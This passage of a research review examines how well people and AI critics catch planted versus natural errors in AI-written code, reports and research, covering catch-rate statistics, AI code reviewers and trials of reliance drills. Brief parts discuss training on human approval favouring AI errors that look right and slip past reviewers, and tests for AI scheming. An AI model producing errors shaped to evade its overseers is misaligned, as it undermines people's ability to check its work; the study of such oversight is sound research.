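On the clean copies, the stronger systems' comments about mathematics were false 30% of the time in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% for general comments. A reader could use these figures to decide which comments to verify first. However, AI models and automatic checks did most of the judging, and a person checked the scoring of detections for only one paper. The severity grades also can't be compared across types of error, so a "subtle" citation error may be much harder to find than a "subtle" numerical one.

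### A strict critic in an astrophysics pipeline

A critic that can block work, not just comment on it, must also let sound work through. In *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research*, Zhou (2026) tested such a critic in a system whose AI agents write their own data-analysis tools. Each new tool must pass automatic checks and then a code review by an AI model from a different company. A person decides whether to add the tool to the trusted collection.

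Zhou planted 65 defects, including invented data, a confusion between degrees and radians, and tests that could never fail. Eleven were based on errors that the AI reviewer had objected to during earlier work. Zhou planted four of the wrong calculations twice, once with a test that would expose the mistake and once with a test that would miss it. The automatic checks stopped all four when the test could expose the mistake and none when it couldn't, so the AI reviewer is needed to catch mistakes that the tests miss.

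Altogether, the automatic checks stopped 18 defects. The AI reviewer stopped 46 of the other 47. Another AI model read the reviewer's stated reasons and judged that it had named the planted defect in 44 of those 46 cases. The only defect to get through was a test that checked nothing. When Zhou repeated the experiment with one of the automatic checks switched off, the reviewer rejected that defect too, so its verdict on the same code could change from one run to the next.

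But the reviewer also rejected 40 of the 69 changes in which Zhou had planted no bugs. If one in ten of the changes it reviewed were defective, only about 16% of its rejections would be of defective changes. *RTLReviewBench* describes false rejection as the failure most likely to make an AI reviewer unusable.

Zhou compared eight models in this role and chose the one that caught the most defects, although it also rejected the most sound changes. Its d′, which measures how well a reviewer tells flawed work from sound work, is about 1.7 under the corrected formula. Another model rejected no sound changes and, like every model tested, caught at least 31 of the 47 defects, so its d′ must be at least 2.8. It told flawed changes from sound ones better than the chosen model did, but rejected changes less readily.

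The strict model may still be the right choice. Zhou argues that a false rejection only leads to another review and uses up one of the five attempts allowed for each tool. That is a smaller loss than a wrong scientific result, but the attempts can run out. In one set of ten trials, three ended without a tool because the reviewer rejected the final attempt.

The strict model may also be better than its false rejections suggest, because most of the objections to the supposedly sound changes pointed to real weaknesses, usually in the tests. Zhou's experiment leaves out the person who makes the final decision, so it can't show whether reading the AI's review helps that person judge a tool.

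### Testing the person and the critic together

*FindTheFlaws*, *FLAWS*, the peer-review audit and Zhou's benchmark can all rank critics and show which errors each one misses, but not what a person will do with the comments. A busy reviewer may ignore a correct warning, act on a false one, or stop looking for errors after the last comment. In the eye-tracking study of mammography, readers found far fewer of the cancers the software had missed than they did when working without it.

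A critic can therefore improve the overall result while making people worse at finding what it misses. Suppose a test contains 100 planted errors, of which the critic flags 70, and 100 clean items:

| | Person alone | Person with critic | Critic alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caught, of the 70 errors the critic flags | 40 | 63 | 70 |
| Caught, of the 30 errors the critic misses | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| All errors caught | 52 | 68 | 70 |
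| Clean items wrongly flagged | 5 | 8 | 20 |

The critic raises the person's total from 52 to 68, but the person now searches less carefully and would otherwise have caught 75. The critic alone catches slightly more than the two together, though it raises many more false alarms. The organisation needs all three columns to tell whether to change the critic, change how people use it, or do neither.

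To fill in the table, the organiser should assign items at random to people working alone or with the critic, and nobody should see the same item twice. Saunders and colleagues similarly gave the versions of each task to different people. Both groups should have the same time limit, and someone who doesn't know which group a reviewer was in should score the result.

Tests of assisted review should measure the reviewer's final decision or correction, because a judge may prefer an assisted review for being longer or better written even if it leads to the same decision. McAleese and colleagues avoided this in one experiment. They gave contractors two solutions to a hard programming problem, one that passed its tests and one that failed, and asked them to pick the correct one within 20 minutes without running any code. An early version of the critic made no significant difference to their accuracy.

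This result is consistent with their other results, because the problems were harder and the critic often couldn't spot the bugs itself. But it shows that a critic whose comments people like won't necessarily help them reach the right answer. Much stronger models now exist, so the experiment is worth repeating.

To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement as large as the one Saunders and colleagues found, from 27% to 45%, the test needs about 110 responses in each group. For the same chance of detecting the loss of thoroughness in the table, from 12 to five out of 30, each group needs to give about 55 responses to errors that the critic misses. If the critic flags 70% of errors, the organiser has to plant more than 180 per group to get that many misses.

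Running the critic before the test reduces this number. The organiser can then include more of the errors the critic missed, and weight the results afterwards to match the original mix. The same run shows which clean items the critic made false comments on, and the test should include some of those to see whether people reject the comments. The comments should stay fixed throughout the test so that every reviewer who gets an item with the critic sees the same ones.

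## Whether catch rates on planted errors hold for natural ones

A reviewer who catches 65% of planted errors may catch a much lower share of the errors an AI system makes by accident, or a higher one. Until an organisation knows which, it can't use the 65% to estimate how many errors got through, and it may choose the wrong reviewer if it compares them on planted errors. Few studies have compared planted and natural errors directly, and most of those tested AI reviewers, not people.

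### What has to match

A catch rate transfers if three things are the same in the test as in ordinary work: the mix of error types, the difficulty of the errors within each type, and the way the reviewer behaves. The mix and the difficulty both matter because of the arithmetic of an overall catch rate:

overall catch rate = sum, over all types, of (share of errors of that type × catch rate for that type)

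If the organiser plants too few omissions, omissions get too little weight in the overall catch rate. If the planted omissions are more obvious than natural ones, the catch rate for omissions is too high, even if people can't tell the planted errors from real ones. These two mistakes can happen to cancel out and leave the overall rate right, but they may stop cancelling out when a new version of the AI system makes different errors.

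People may behave differently in a test because they expect errors or have more time. An AI reviewer's behaviour depends on its instructions. *RTLReviewBench* first asked GPT-4.1 for a verdict on a chip design, followed by a reason. When GPT-4.1 had to trace the design's behaviour before giving a verdict, its false rejections fell from 59% to 19%, but the share of bugs it missed rose from 2% to 9%.

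Sometimes an organisation only needs to know which of two reviewers is better, and planted errors can show this even when the catch rates don't hold for natural errors. If planted errors are easier for both reviewers by a similar amount, both rates will be too high, but the better reviewer will still rank first.

Reviewers with different strengths can rank differently on planted and natural errors. Suppose reviewer A catches 90% of local slips, such as a wrong number, and 20% of omissions, while reviewer B catches 70% of slips and 40% of omissions. If 70% of the planted errors are slips and the rest are omissions, A catches 69% of them and B catches 61%. If only 30% of natural errors are slips, A catches 41% and B catches 49%. Comparing reviewers on each type of error separately avoids this mistake.

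### AI reviewers on natural and planted bugs

The cleanest comparison uses 42 chip designs from *RTLReviewBench*. For each design, the researchers had a correct version, a mutant of it, and a version that a code-writing AI model had got wrong by accident. Twelve AI models judged the versions one at a time. They missed 28 of 504 natural bugs (5.6%) and 9 of 504 mutants (1.8%).

Catch rates of 98% for mutants and 94% for real bugs mean that 2% of mutants and 6% of real bugs get through. Someone who used the mutants to predict how many bugs would get through would therefore expect only a third of the true number.

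Both kinds of bug were in the same designs, so harder designs can't explain the gap. Ten of the 12 models missed more natural bugs than mutants, one missed equal numbers, and one missed no natural bugs and one mutant. However, the 504 responses cover only 42 bugs of each kind, so a few difficult bugs could account for many of the misses. The researchers suggest that the gap arises because a mutant changes one visible symbol, whereas an AI model's own bug is part of code that it generated to look right. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it.

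The miss rate also varied with the kind of mutant. In a slightly larger set of 50 mutants, the models missed 5% of those that swapped the two outcomes of a condition and none of those that swapped logical operators. An organiser who had planted only the first kind would have measured a miss rate close to the rate for natural errors.

The mutants did identify the weakest reviewer, Llama 3.3 70B, which missed the most bugs of both kinds. They were less useful for comparing good reviewers, because six models caught every mutant but missed one to three natural bugs each. Ranking all 12 models by overall accuracy gives nearly the same order with either kind of bug (a rank correlation of about 0.95), but mostly because both rankings include the same correct designs, and rejecting those was the models' most common mistake.

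Kumar, Bararia and Raj (2026), in *Bigger Isn't Always Better*, found a much larger gap when they tested five AI models on 150 code changes. For 100 of these, a program had injected a known bug into a short template. The other 50 were bug fixes from open-source projects such as React and Flask. The best model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored an F1 of 0.847 on the changes with injected bugs and 0.066 on those from open-source projects. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of labelled bugs that a reviewer finds with the share of its comments that match a label, so false alarms also lower the score.

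Much of this gap may come from the labels. The researchers knew where each synthetic bug was, but for the real changes they labeled every piece of code that the fix had removed or altered as a bug. Nobody checked these labels, and Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that some may mark routine tidying. Their totals imply more than four labels per real change, compared with about one per synthetic change, so a model could find the actual bug and still appear to have missed most of the labeled ones.

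The paper also doesn't say that the researchers reversed the fixes. If they showed the models each change as its programmer submitted it, the models were reviewing fixes and were marked down for not reporting the bugs those fixes removed.

The real changes were also much longer, with a median of 117 lines compared with five for the synthetic ones. Kumar and colleagues call length the dominant predictor of performance, but their data can't separate the effect of length from that of source, because no synthetic change was longer than 40 lines and 48 of the 50 real ones had about 50 lines or more.

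A second test, on a benchmark of 50 other real changes whose problems were listed by people, gives a better idea of the gap. The same model had an F1 score of 0.364, more than five times its score with automatic labels but less than half its score on synthetic bugs. The projects and the scoring also differed, so the remaining gap is only a rough guide to how much harder natural bugs are.

Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed at the top of the ranking and beat the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the synthetic changes, the real ones and the second benchmark. Minimax M2.7 fell from second on synthetic bugs to last on real ones, but all the scores on real bugs in the main test were so close to zero that the order of the weaker models means little.

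### People and natural errors

For people, the closest comparison comes from an introductory programming course at the University of Auckland. In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026) analysed how 917 students dealt with buggy code that an AI model had written from their instructions. The system ran each program against hidden tests. If the program failed, the student received it unchanged, with its natural bug. If it passed, the model planted a small bug so that the program still ran but failed a test. Students saw which test had failed but not whether the bug was natural or planted.

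On the first buggy program of a session, students succeeded at their next attempt 90% of the time with planted bugs and 51% of the time with natural ones. The scoring exaggerates this difference. Students could edit the code or send the AI new instructions. New instructions counted as a success if the AI's next program was correct before the system planted another bug in it. With a planted bug, the AI had already written a correct program, so it would probably do so again even if the student had understood nothing.

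The comparison is fairer among students who edited the code, who fixed 92% of planted bugs and 63% of natural ones. The gap also appeared within each of the four tasks that had enough data, so it doesn't arise only because harder tasks produced more natural bugs.

These are repair rates, not catch rates, because the students already knew from the failed test that something was wrong. Pădurean and colleagues also warn against concluding that a bug's source caused the difference. The system planted bugs only in programs that were otherwise correct, while natural bugs often came from instructions that described the wrong task. The median repair changed four characters for a planted bug and 24 for a natural one.

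The experiment does show that if an organiser only alters finished, correct work, reviewers never see work from an AI system that misunderstood the assignment. To plant that kind of error, the organiser could have a model write a report from a slightly altered brief, then give the reviewer the report with the original brief.

Radiologists caught similar shares of the planted errors used by Gertz and colleagues and the natural errors used by Zhou and colleagues, but these were separate experiments with different readers, hospitals and languages.

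In *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance* (2026), Wang, Zhang and colleagues had three radiologists proofread 300 reports containing 335 natural errors. The radiologists found and correctly classified 45%, 53% and 67% of the errors. Errors they noticed but misclassified didn't count, so their actual catch rates may have been higher.

Planted errors are sometimes harder than natural ones. AI models repaired far fewer of the synthetic bugs made by Chen and colleagues than of real bugs, and the bugs that contractors inserted to train CriticGPT were harder for people to catch than the natural bugs in its test set. An organisation therefore can't estimate its catch rate on natural errors by subtracting a standard amount from its rate on planted ones.

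### What mutants show about real faults

Software testers have studied a similar problem for decades, using automated tests in place of reviewers. They plant a small error in a copy of a program, called a mutant, and count the mutant as detected if at least one test fails on it. In 2014 Just and colleagues showed across several Java projects that test sets that detect more mutants also tend to be better at detecting real faults. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski, 2025) reports that researchers later found the same relationship at Google and in a larger collection of faults.

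But mutants often don't resemble real faults. In *A new perspective on the competent programmer hypothesis*, Stein, Herbold and colleagues (2021) started with the corrected code for 397 real bugs in five Java projects and had a program search for a chain of standard mutations that would recreate each bug. They concluded that the usual mutations can't reliably recreate real bugs, mainly because they don't add new method calls or whole blocks of code.

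These findings are compatible because a thorough set of tests will detect many kinds of damage to a program. Even crude planted faults can therefore show which of two sets is more thorough. This is evidence that a ranking based on planted faults can also hold for natural ones, even if the two kinds of fault don't look alike.

The research on mutants is weaker evidence about human reviewers. A test detects any fault that changes the result it checks, whereas a person has to notice what is wrong or think of what is missing. In the school's exam function, a single well-chosen test could expose either a flipped comparison or a missing rule, but a reader has to look for them in different places. The research makes it reasonable to expect that planted errors can separate people who read the work from people who don't, but it gives no reason to trust the catch rate itself.

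The method of planting faults also affects how closely they resemble real ones. In machine learning, an organiser can change the training program or data and retrain the model, or change a model that has already been trained. Ahmed and colleagues found that faults introduced before training behaved significantly more like real ones. However, these faults take far more computing, because each requires a new training run.

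### Whether AI errors are selected to look right

Natural AI errors might be unusually hard to catch because of how developers train the models. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, makes this argument about AI-generated safety research. Training on human approval discourages errors that people notice and can reward errors they overlook, as it did with ChatGPT's code. The errors that remain are then mostly ones later reviewers are likely to overlook too.

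A person who plants an error by hand doesn't put it through this selection, and may not think of some AI errors at all. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that writes a test for scheming (the secret pursuit of a hidden goal) and names the file "scheming_test.py". The name could reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to make that mistake, so a reviewer might not look for it.

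The paper doesn't measure how large either effect is. The argument is most convincing for work whose quality people can't judge reliably, such as deciding what an experiment implies. It is weaker for code when developers train the model by running tests on the code it writes. Such training favours errors that the tests miss, and a human reader may find some of those easily.

Errors can also become harder to catch while fewer of them get through. Suppose an older model makes 100 errors in 1,000 reports and reviewers catch 80. A newer model makes 30 and reviewers catch 15. The catch rate has fallen from 80% to 50%, but the number of missed errors has fallen from 20 to 15. If the organisation keeps planting the old kinds of error, it could still measure 80% and wrongly expect only six of the newer model's 30 errors to get through.

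The results from *RTLReviewBench* fit the argument but don't test it, because the reviewers were AI models and mutants may be easy to catch for other reasons. In a proper test, several versions of one model, taken from different stages of training on human approval, would do tasks with known answers. Human reviewers would check the work without knowing which version produced it. If the argument is right, they should catch a smaller share of the later versions' natural errors than of the earlier versions' errors of the same type.

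The researchers should also plant identical errors in work from every version. If reviewers get worse at finding those too, the cause is probably something other than the natural errors, such as more polished writing that makes people less careful.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest two sources of tasks with known answers: problems that experts can check but other people can't, and completed research projects that are too recent for the model to have learned about. They also propose an exercise in which one team has an AI agent hide errors in a set of research papers and another team tries to find them with AI help. This would show which errors can get past a review, but not how often natural errors do, because the agent would be hiding its errors on purpose.

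### Correcting for the mix of errors

An organiser who knows the natural mix of errors can correct a planted catch rate for it. Between them, reviewers A and B catch an average of 80% of local slips and 30% of omissions. In a test with 70% slips and 30% omissions, their overall catch rate is:

0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 30% = 65%

If the errors in their ordinary work are 30% slips and 70% omissions, the corrected rate is:

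0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 30% = 45%

The organiser can't estimate the natural mix directly from the errors that reviewers find, because easily caught types are over-represented among them. Suppose reviewers have found 24 slips and 21 omissions in ordinary work. Weighting the catch rates by those shares would give an overall rate of about 57%. Dividing each number by the catch rate for its type gives a better estimate of how many errors there were: 24 / 0.8 = 30 slips and 21 / 0.3 = 70 omissions. These totals give the 30/70 mix and the 45% overall catch rate. This calculation still leaves out any type of error that reviewers never catch.

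The correction also makes the estimate less precise. With 70 planted slips and 30 planted omissions, the margin of error is about eight percentage points before the correction and 12 after it, because the correction gives most of the weight to the 30 omissions. Planting 30 slips and 70 omissions would have reduced the corrected margin to about nine points. These margins hold only if the organiser knows the natural mix exactly.

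The data from Zhou and colleagues show how far this correction can go, though for an AI reviewer. The model DeepSeek-R1 caught 94% of 148 errors that researchers had inserted into English radiology reports, but 83% of 120 natural errors in Chinese reports. The two sets had different mixes:

| Type of error | Share of inserted errors | Share of natural errors | Inserted errors caught | Natural errors caught |
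|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | 10% | 27% | 67% | 78% |
| Addition | 13% | 16% | 84% | 53% |
| Wrong meaning | 24% | 23% | 100% | 93% |
| Wrong location | 28% | 24% | 98% | 97% |
| Other | 26% | 11% | 100% | 92% |

Applying the catch rates for inserted errors to the mix of natural errors gives an overall catch rate of 88%, so the difference in mix explains a little over half of the 11-point gap. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which caught 93% of the inserted errors and 80% of the natural ones, it explains about a third of the gap.

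The rest of the gap could come from differences in difficulty, language or hospital, or from chance. DeepSeek-R1 caught a larger share of natural omissions than of inserted ones, although there were only 15 inserted omissions. The researchers had also used it to help search the Chinese reports for errors when preparing the answer key, which may have raised its score on natural errors.

Correcting for the mix of error types doesn't account for natural errors that may be harder to catch than planted ones of the same type. If reviewers A and B catch 30% of planted omissions but only 15% of natural ones, their true overall catch rate is about 35%, not 45%. The organiser has to examine ordinary work to detect this difference.

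### Checking the estimate against ordinary work

One way to check is to have experts reread a random sample of the work that reviewers approved. Suppose reviewers check 2,000 AI-written reports, correctly reject 60 and approve 1,940. If they catch 65% of flawed reports, they approved about 32 flawed ones, compared with about 73 if they catch 45%.

Experts then reread 400 of the approved reports and find that 15 are flawed. That suggests about 73 flawed reports among all 1,940, so the estimated catch rate is:

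60 / (60 + 73) ≈ 45%

The 95% interval runs from about 34% to 59%, which excludes 65%. The experts need more time than the original reviewers had, and the organiser should mix in some rejected reports so that the experts don't assume every report has passed.

Experts miss errors too. If they catch only 80% of the flawed reports in their sample, about 91 got past the reviewers, and the reviewers' catch rate is closer to 40%. The organiser could plant errors in the sample to measure the experts' catch rate, but that rate might not hold for natural errors.

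Wang and colleagues did this kind of rereading on an unusually large scale. Two radiologists with 18 and 21 years of experience independently read 95,582 routine reports from one hospital, which junior radiologists had drafted and senior ones had already reviewed. The two confirmed at least one error in 4.6% of the reports.

Their published agreement figures imply that both experts flagged about 3,800 reports and that about 2,000 more were flagged by only one of them. The experts initially disagreed, then, about roughly a third of the reports that either had flagged. They also saw only the text, so they couldn't detect a report that was consistent but described the scan wrongly. Most organisations would have to use a sample. In 1,000 reports with the same error rate, the experts would find about 46 flawed ones, and the interval for the true rate would be about 3% to 6%.

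The organisation can also track defects that come to light later. Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) that AI companies record the share of AI-generated code, analyses and other research output that has defects, broken down by how much oversight each piece received. A company would need a system for tagging its output and tracing defects back to it. Chan and colleagues consider this the most laborious of the oversight measures they recommend to companies.

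The tag should record who reviewed the item, when, and which AI system produced it, so that defects found later can be used to check the catch rate. When a defect appears, someone has to establish that it was there during the review. If reviewers caught 60 flawed reports and another 12 turn out to be flawed over the next year, the catch rate for that batch was at most 60 / 72, or 83%. Each further missed report that is discovered lowers that limit. Tracking can therefore show that a planted catch rate of 95% was too high for natural errors, but it can't confirm that a rate of 65% was right.

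Comparing defect counts across levels of oversight can also mislead. If managers send the riskiest work to the most careful reviewers, that work may have the most defects even though the reviewers are doing well. The kinds of defect are often more useful than the number. If most are omissions, the organiser should plant more omissions in the next test and give them more weight in the estimate.

Experts rereading the work can find only the errors they recognise, and tracking finds only those that later cause problems or get rechecked. Both methods would miss a plausible but wrong conclusion in a research report that nobody tries to reproduce. If training does favour errors that look right, more of the remaining errors will be of this kind.

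## Whether planting errors keeps reviewers alert

Planted errors might make reviewers more careful, which would be useful even if the measured catch rate doesn't hold for natural errors. People seem to check an automated system more closely after they see it fail. But the experiments that show this lasted only a few hours, and in one of them the extra care didn't extend to a different kind of failure.

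### Four ways planting might work

Expecting to be tested might be enough to keep reviewers alert. If they know that any item could contain a planted error, they have a reason to read every item. This effect should last as long as they believe the programme is running, and it should extend to every kind of error because they don't know what the organiser will plant next.

Planting also gives reviewers more errors to find. Since the 1940s, psychologists have found that people who watch for rare signals detect fewer of them as a session goes on. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that simple practice doesn't overcome complacency about automated systems. If frequent errors keep people looking, the benefit should end soon after the planting stops. The benefit could extend to kinds of error that weren't planted, though people who expect more errors may also raise more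 false alarms.

The organiser would have to plant a lot of errors to keep reviewers alert. At the rate used in Hunter and colleagues' email drill, a thousand drafts that already contained 10 natural errors would contain 11, and the doctors reviewing them would hardly notice the difference.

Feedback after a miss could show reviewers that their usual checks aren't good enough. The effect should be strongest right after the feedback and weaken as they see more sound work. How far it extends to other kinds of error depends on the lesson they draw. A doctor who misses a wrong dose in an email may read every email more slowly, or just start checking doses.

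Finally, reviewers may get better at spotting particular kinds of error by practising on them. A programmer who has missed three unhandled edge cases may start looking for them in every function. This skill should last after the planting stops, but it probably won't help much with other kinds of error.

The right design depends on which of these matters most. If the benefit comes mainly from expecting planted errors, announcing the programme and planting a few may be enough. If it comes from feedback and fades within a day, a doctor who meets one planted error every five weeks would be more alert on about one working day in 25.

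There is a little evidence that expecting errors helps people notice them. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, 93% of participants who were warned about AI errors later said they had noticed some, compared with 81.6% of those who weren't. But these are self-reports, and the warning may have made participants more likely to say they had noticed errors.

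### When a coding agent fails

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people who knew some Python complete six short programming tasks with an AI coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct. In two it had a silent defect, meaning one that the automatic checks didn't catch. In the other two it failed the checks, and a comment pointed out the problem. The researchers told participants that the checks covered only basic functions and didn't guarantee that the code met every requirement.

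In one task, the agent had to calculate what each member owed, and the faulty version ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this error, but testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which there were results, or 39%. They fixed 75% of the refund defects but only 8% of those in a timetable task, where the code wrongly merged back-to-back classes. In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did something beyond the compulsory check, but in 23 cases they did only something generic, such as asking the agent to check its own work. In five cases, they produced evidence of the defect but misread it.

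People who missed a defect were usually sure of their work. In 34 of the 43 unresolved cases, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at four or five out of five. Time spent on the task was a better sign of whether they had resolved the defect. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes when they had and 5.8 minutes when they hadn't, although some of the extra time presumably went into fixing it.

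Each participant did three tasks, saw the results and did three more. The share of silent defects they resolved rose from 27.8% (10 of 36) in the first round to 51.4% (18 of 35) in the second. They were no more likely to go beyond the compulsory check, but they seem to have checked better. When their checks exposed a defect, they recognised it in 11 of 15 cases in the first round and 19 of 20 in the second. Their average confidence barely changed, from 4.17 to 4.09.

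Feedback may have caused this improvement, but no group did both rounds without it. By the second round, everyone had also practised with the software, learned what sort of task to expect and seen the agent fail. One participant who had failed a task said, "That made me think there might be a trap in the questions", and reported checking more thoroughly afterwards. This person had started to expect a test, which is different from learning how to check.

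The comparison also can't show the effect of planting defects, because everyone received the same number of them. Measuring that effect would require another group whose agent made only natural errors.

Dissanayake and colleagues also examined whether a visible failure made people more careful on the next task. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came straight after a visible failure. When a task with correct code came in between, they resolved one of 11 (9.1%). The researchers suggest that the failure made people alert and that a single success may have undone this.

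They call the evidence suggestive, and even that may overstate it. The 11 tasks came from only six people. Even if every task were independent, the 95% interval would run from 29% to 71% for the 50% figure and from almost zero to 41% for the 9.1% figure. The pattern is also odd, because participants resolved 38.9% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in the same round. If a failure makes people alert and the effect wears off, the rate should fall back to about 39%, not to 9%.

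The paper reports a rate of 40% for all silent defects that came after a visible failure, almost the same as for those that came before one. Its counts for the two sequences add up to 13 of 35, or 37%, so they seem to leave out one case. The comparison is also muddled because half of the "before" tasks were in the second round, when participants had already seen a visible failure in the first.

A visible failure is also a poor substitute for a planted error. It comes with a failed check and an explanation, whereas a reviewer who misses a planted error doesn't find out about it until the organiser reveals it.

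### Training people on systems that fail

Experiments with simulated control rooms come closer to isolating the effect of failures, because they compare people who experienced a failure with people who were only warned. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 24 engineering students supervise the life-support system of a simulated spacecraft. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair.

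The researchers told all the students that the aid might fail. For half of them, it also missed two of the ten faults during training, and the experimenter told them which faults they had detected.

In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed one. Of the students who had received only a warning, 80% overlooked this fault, compared with 18% of those who had experienced misses in training. When the aid missed another fault later in the session, 22% of the warned students and 18% of the others overlooked it. The warned students had apparently learned about as much from one miss during the test as the others had from their training.

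The benefit didn't extend to another kind of failure. At the end of the test the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of the students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. Students who had experienced missed alarms looked at the system's readings more often while no alarm was on, but they didn't check diagnoses any more thoroughly. A programme that plants only omissions could leave reviewers no better at noticing false statements. But the analysis covered only 23 students, so it could have missed a moderate effect.

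*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) used a similar simulation to study how long the effect lasts. In the second experiment, with 88 students, half received a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. Anyone who accepted it learned it was wrong because the alarm stayed on after the repair. The aid then gave 5 or 20 correct diagnoses in a row, followed by a wrong one at the end. The table shows how many students followed that final diagnosis.

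| Correct diagnoses beforehand | No early failure | One early failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Total | 9 of 44 (20%) | 2 of 44 (5%) |

*Misuse of automation*, an earlier account of the same experiment by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, reports that the researchers had warned every student to cross-check the aid's diagnoses. Experiencing a failure therefore had an effect beyond that of the warning.

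The evidence on how long the effect lasts is mixed. In the two-hour sessions, students who had seen an early failure looked at 97% of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis, compared with 92% for the others, and this gap didn't shrink over time. But after 20 correct diagnoses, two of the students who had seen an early failure followed the final wrong one, compared with three of the others. That difference is too small to tell us much about whether the protection had lasted.

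Some students also looked at the right readings without taking them in. Of the 11 students who followed the final wrong diagnosis, five had opened everything they needed to reject it, and four of those five couldn't correctly recall what they had seen.

The effect in the control-room experiment lasted two hours, much longer than the single task suggested by Dissanayake and colleagues. The experiment is also better evidence because it assigned the early failure at random, but it can't show whether people would still be checking a week later. The students had also practised diagnosing a short list of faults, each with a few readings that would confirm it, while someone reviewing a long AI-written report has no such list.

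### What feedback could add

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people saw the right answer after each piece of AI advice. Within a few rounds, their reliance on the AI had adjusted to match its accuracy. The paper notes that such prompt, clear feedback may be rare outside the laboratory, where results often arrive late and have several possible causes. Planting errors can provide such feedback, but the small effect of simulated phishing training suggests that people may ignore it.

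In *To Tab or Not to Tab*, Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested a coding assistant that plants errors but doesn't yet give feedback on them. It occasionally gave 55 first-year programming students a wrong suggestion, such as code that lowered a counter when it should have raised it. The researchers didn't announce this beforehand. Students who more often accepted suggestions with a single keystroke also accepted more of the planted errors (a correlation of 0.73). This is partly inevitable, since someone who accepts nearly everything will accept the planted errors too.

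Students who rejected more of the planted errors didn't write noticeably better programs. An organiser who adds feedback, as Hutchison and colleagues propose, should therefore measure whether the finished work improves, as well as whether people catch more planted errors.

### A better trial of reliance drills

Hunter and colleagues propose a randomised trial in which about 150 or more medical students would each answer 50 to 100 difficult multiple-choice questions in an hour. One group would work without AI, and another would receive AI advice prepared in advance. A third, the drill group, would receive the same advice plus one or two unscored questions with deliberately wrong advice, and would get feedback on these before continuing.

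To measure over-reliance, the researchers would count the questions that more students answered correctly without AI than with it. They would compare this count between the two groups that had AI advice to see whether the drill reduced it. They would also compare these two groups' overall scores, because a lower score in the drill group could mean that its students had become too suspicious of the AI.

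Random assignment is the right approach, but the proposed count is a noisy measure. Even if the advice made no difference, chance alone would put the unassisted group ahead on nearly half of the questions. It would be better to look at questions the AI got wrong on its own, since those are the errors reviewers need to catch in ordinary work. The researchers could find these questions by running the AI on a large question bank before the trial. The unassisted group's results would show how many of these questions students can answer alone.

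The trial also needs a group that sees planted errors without feedback, which Hunter and colleagues suggest in a footnote. Feedback reveals that the researchers plant errors, so this group should know that from the start. Otherwise, the feedback group might do better only because it expects more tests. Adding a group that hears the announcement but gets no planted errors would give this design:

| Group | Told that advice may be deliberately wrong | Planted errors | Feedback |
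|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | No | No | No |
| AI advice | No | No | No |
| Announcement only | Yes | No | No |
| Planted errors | Yes | Yes | No |
| Full drill | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each AI group differs from the one above it in a single respect, so the researchers could separate the effects of expecting a test, encountering more errors and getting feedback. One or two planted errors are probably too few for this, and ten would be a fairer test. If all ten were of one kind, such as wrong doses, the researchers could also compare how much students improved on natural errors of that kind and on others, to see whether they had learned to spot wrong doses or become more careful in general.

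All the students should return a month later for new questions, with no planted errors, feedback or reminder of the earlier announcement. If the improvement has disappeared by then, an organisation would have to keep planting errors to maintain it.

This trial would need more people. Suppose the share of natural errors that students reject has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. For an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point improvement between two groups, each group needs:

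n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 20² / 10² ≈ 63

Five groups would need about 315 students, plus extra to allow for those who don't return. With 50 students per group, as in the original proposal, the chance of detecting the improvement would be about 70%.

Hunter and colleagues acknowledge that their trial couldn't show whether drills work in other settings. An organisation could run a rougher test on its own work by starting the programme in half of its teams, chosen at random, and in the rest six months later. Experts who don't know which team reviewed an item would reread a sample of approved work from both halves and count the natural errors reviewers had missed.

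### Reviewers who become too suspicious or hunt for plants

A planting programme could make reviewers more inclined to reject work (a shift in response bias) without making them better at telling flawed work from sound work (a higher d′), so that they reject more sound work too. Hunter and colleagues call the rejection of sound AI work under-reliance, and give the example of a doctor who rejects an accurate AI diagnosis.

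Other attempts to change how people use AI advice have had a similar problem. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people made decisions with an AI that was right 75% of the time, and the researchers varied how the interface presented its advice. Participants overrode correct advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7%, which means they rejected about 28% of the correct advice and 39% of the wrong advice. Changing the interface affected how often people agreed with the AI, but not how well they told correct advice from wrong advice. Peh and colleagues cite an experiment in which an AI's explanations made people accept more of its recommendations, whether or not the recommendations were correct.

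If people become equally more suspicious of all advice from an AI that is right 75% of the time, they reject three more correct answers for every extra error they catch. With an AI that is right 98% of the time, they reject 49 more. General suspicion therefore becomes more wasteful as AI systems improve. If a programme leads reviewers to catch more errors but also reject more correct answers, the organiser should stop or change it, unless missing an error does far more harm than rejecting a correct answer.

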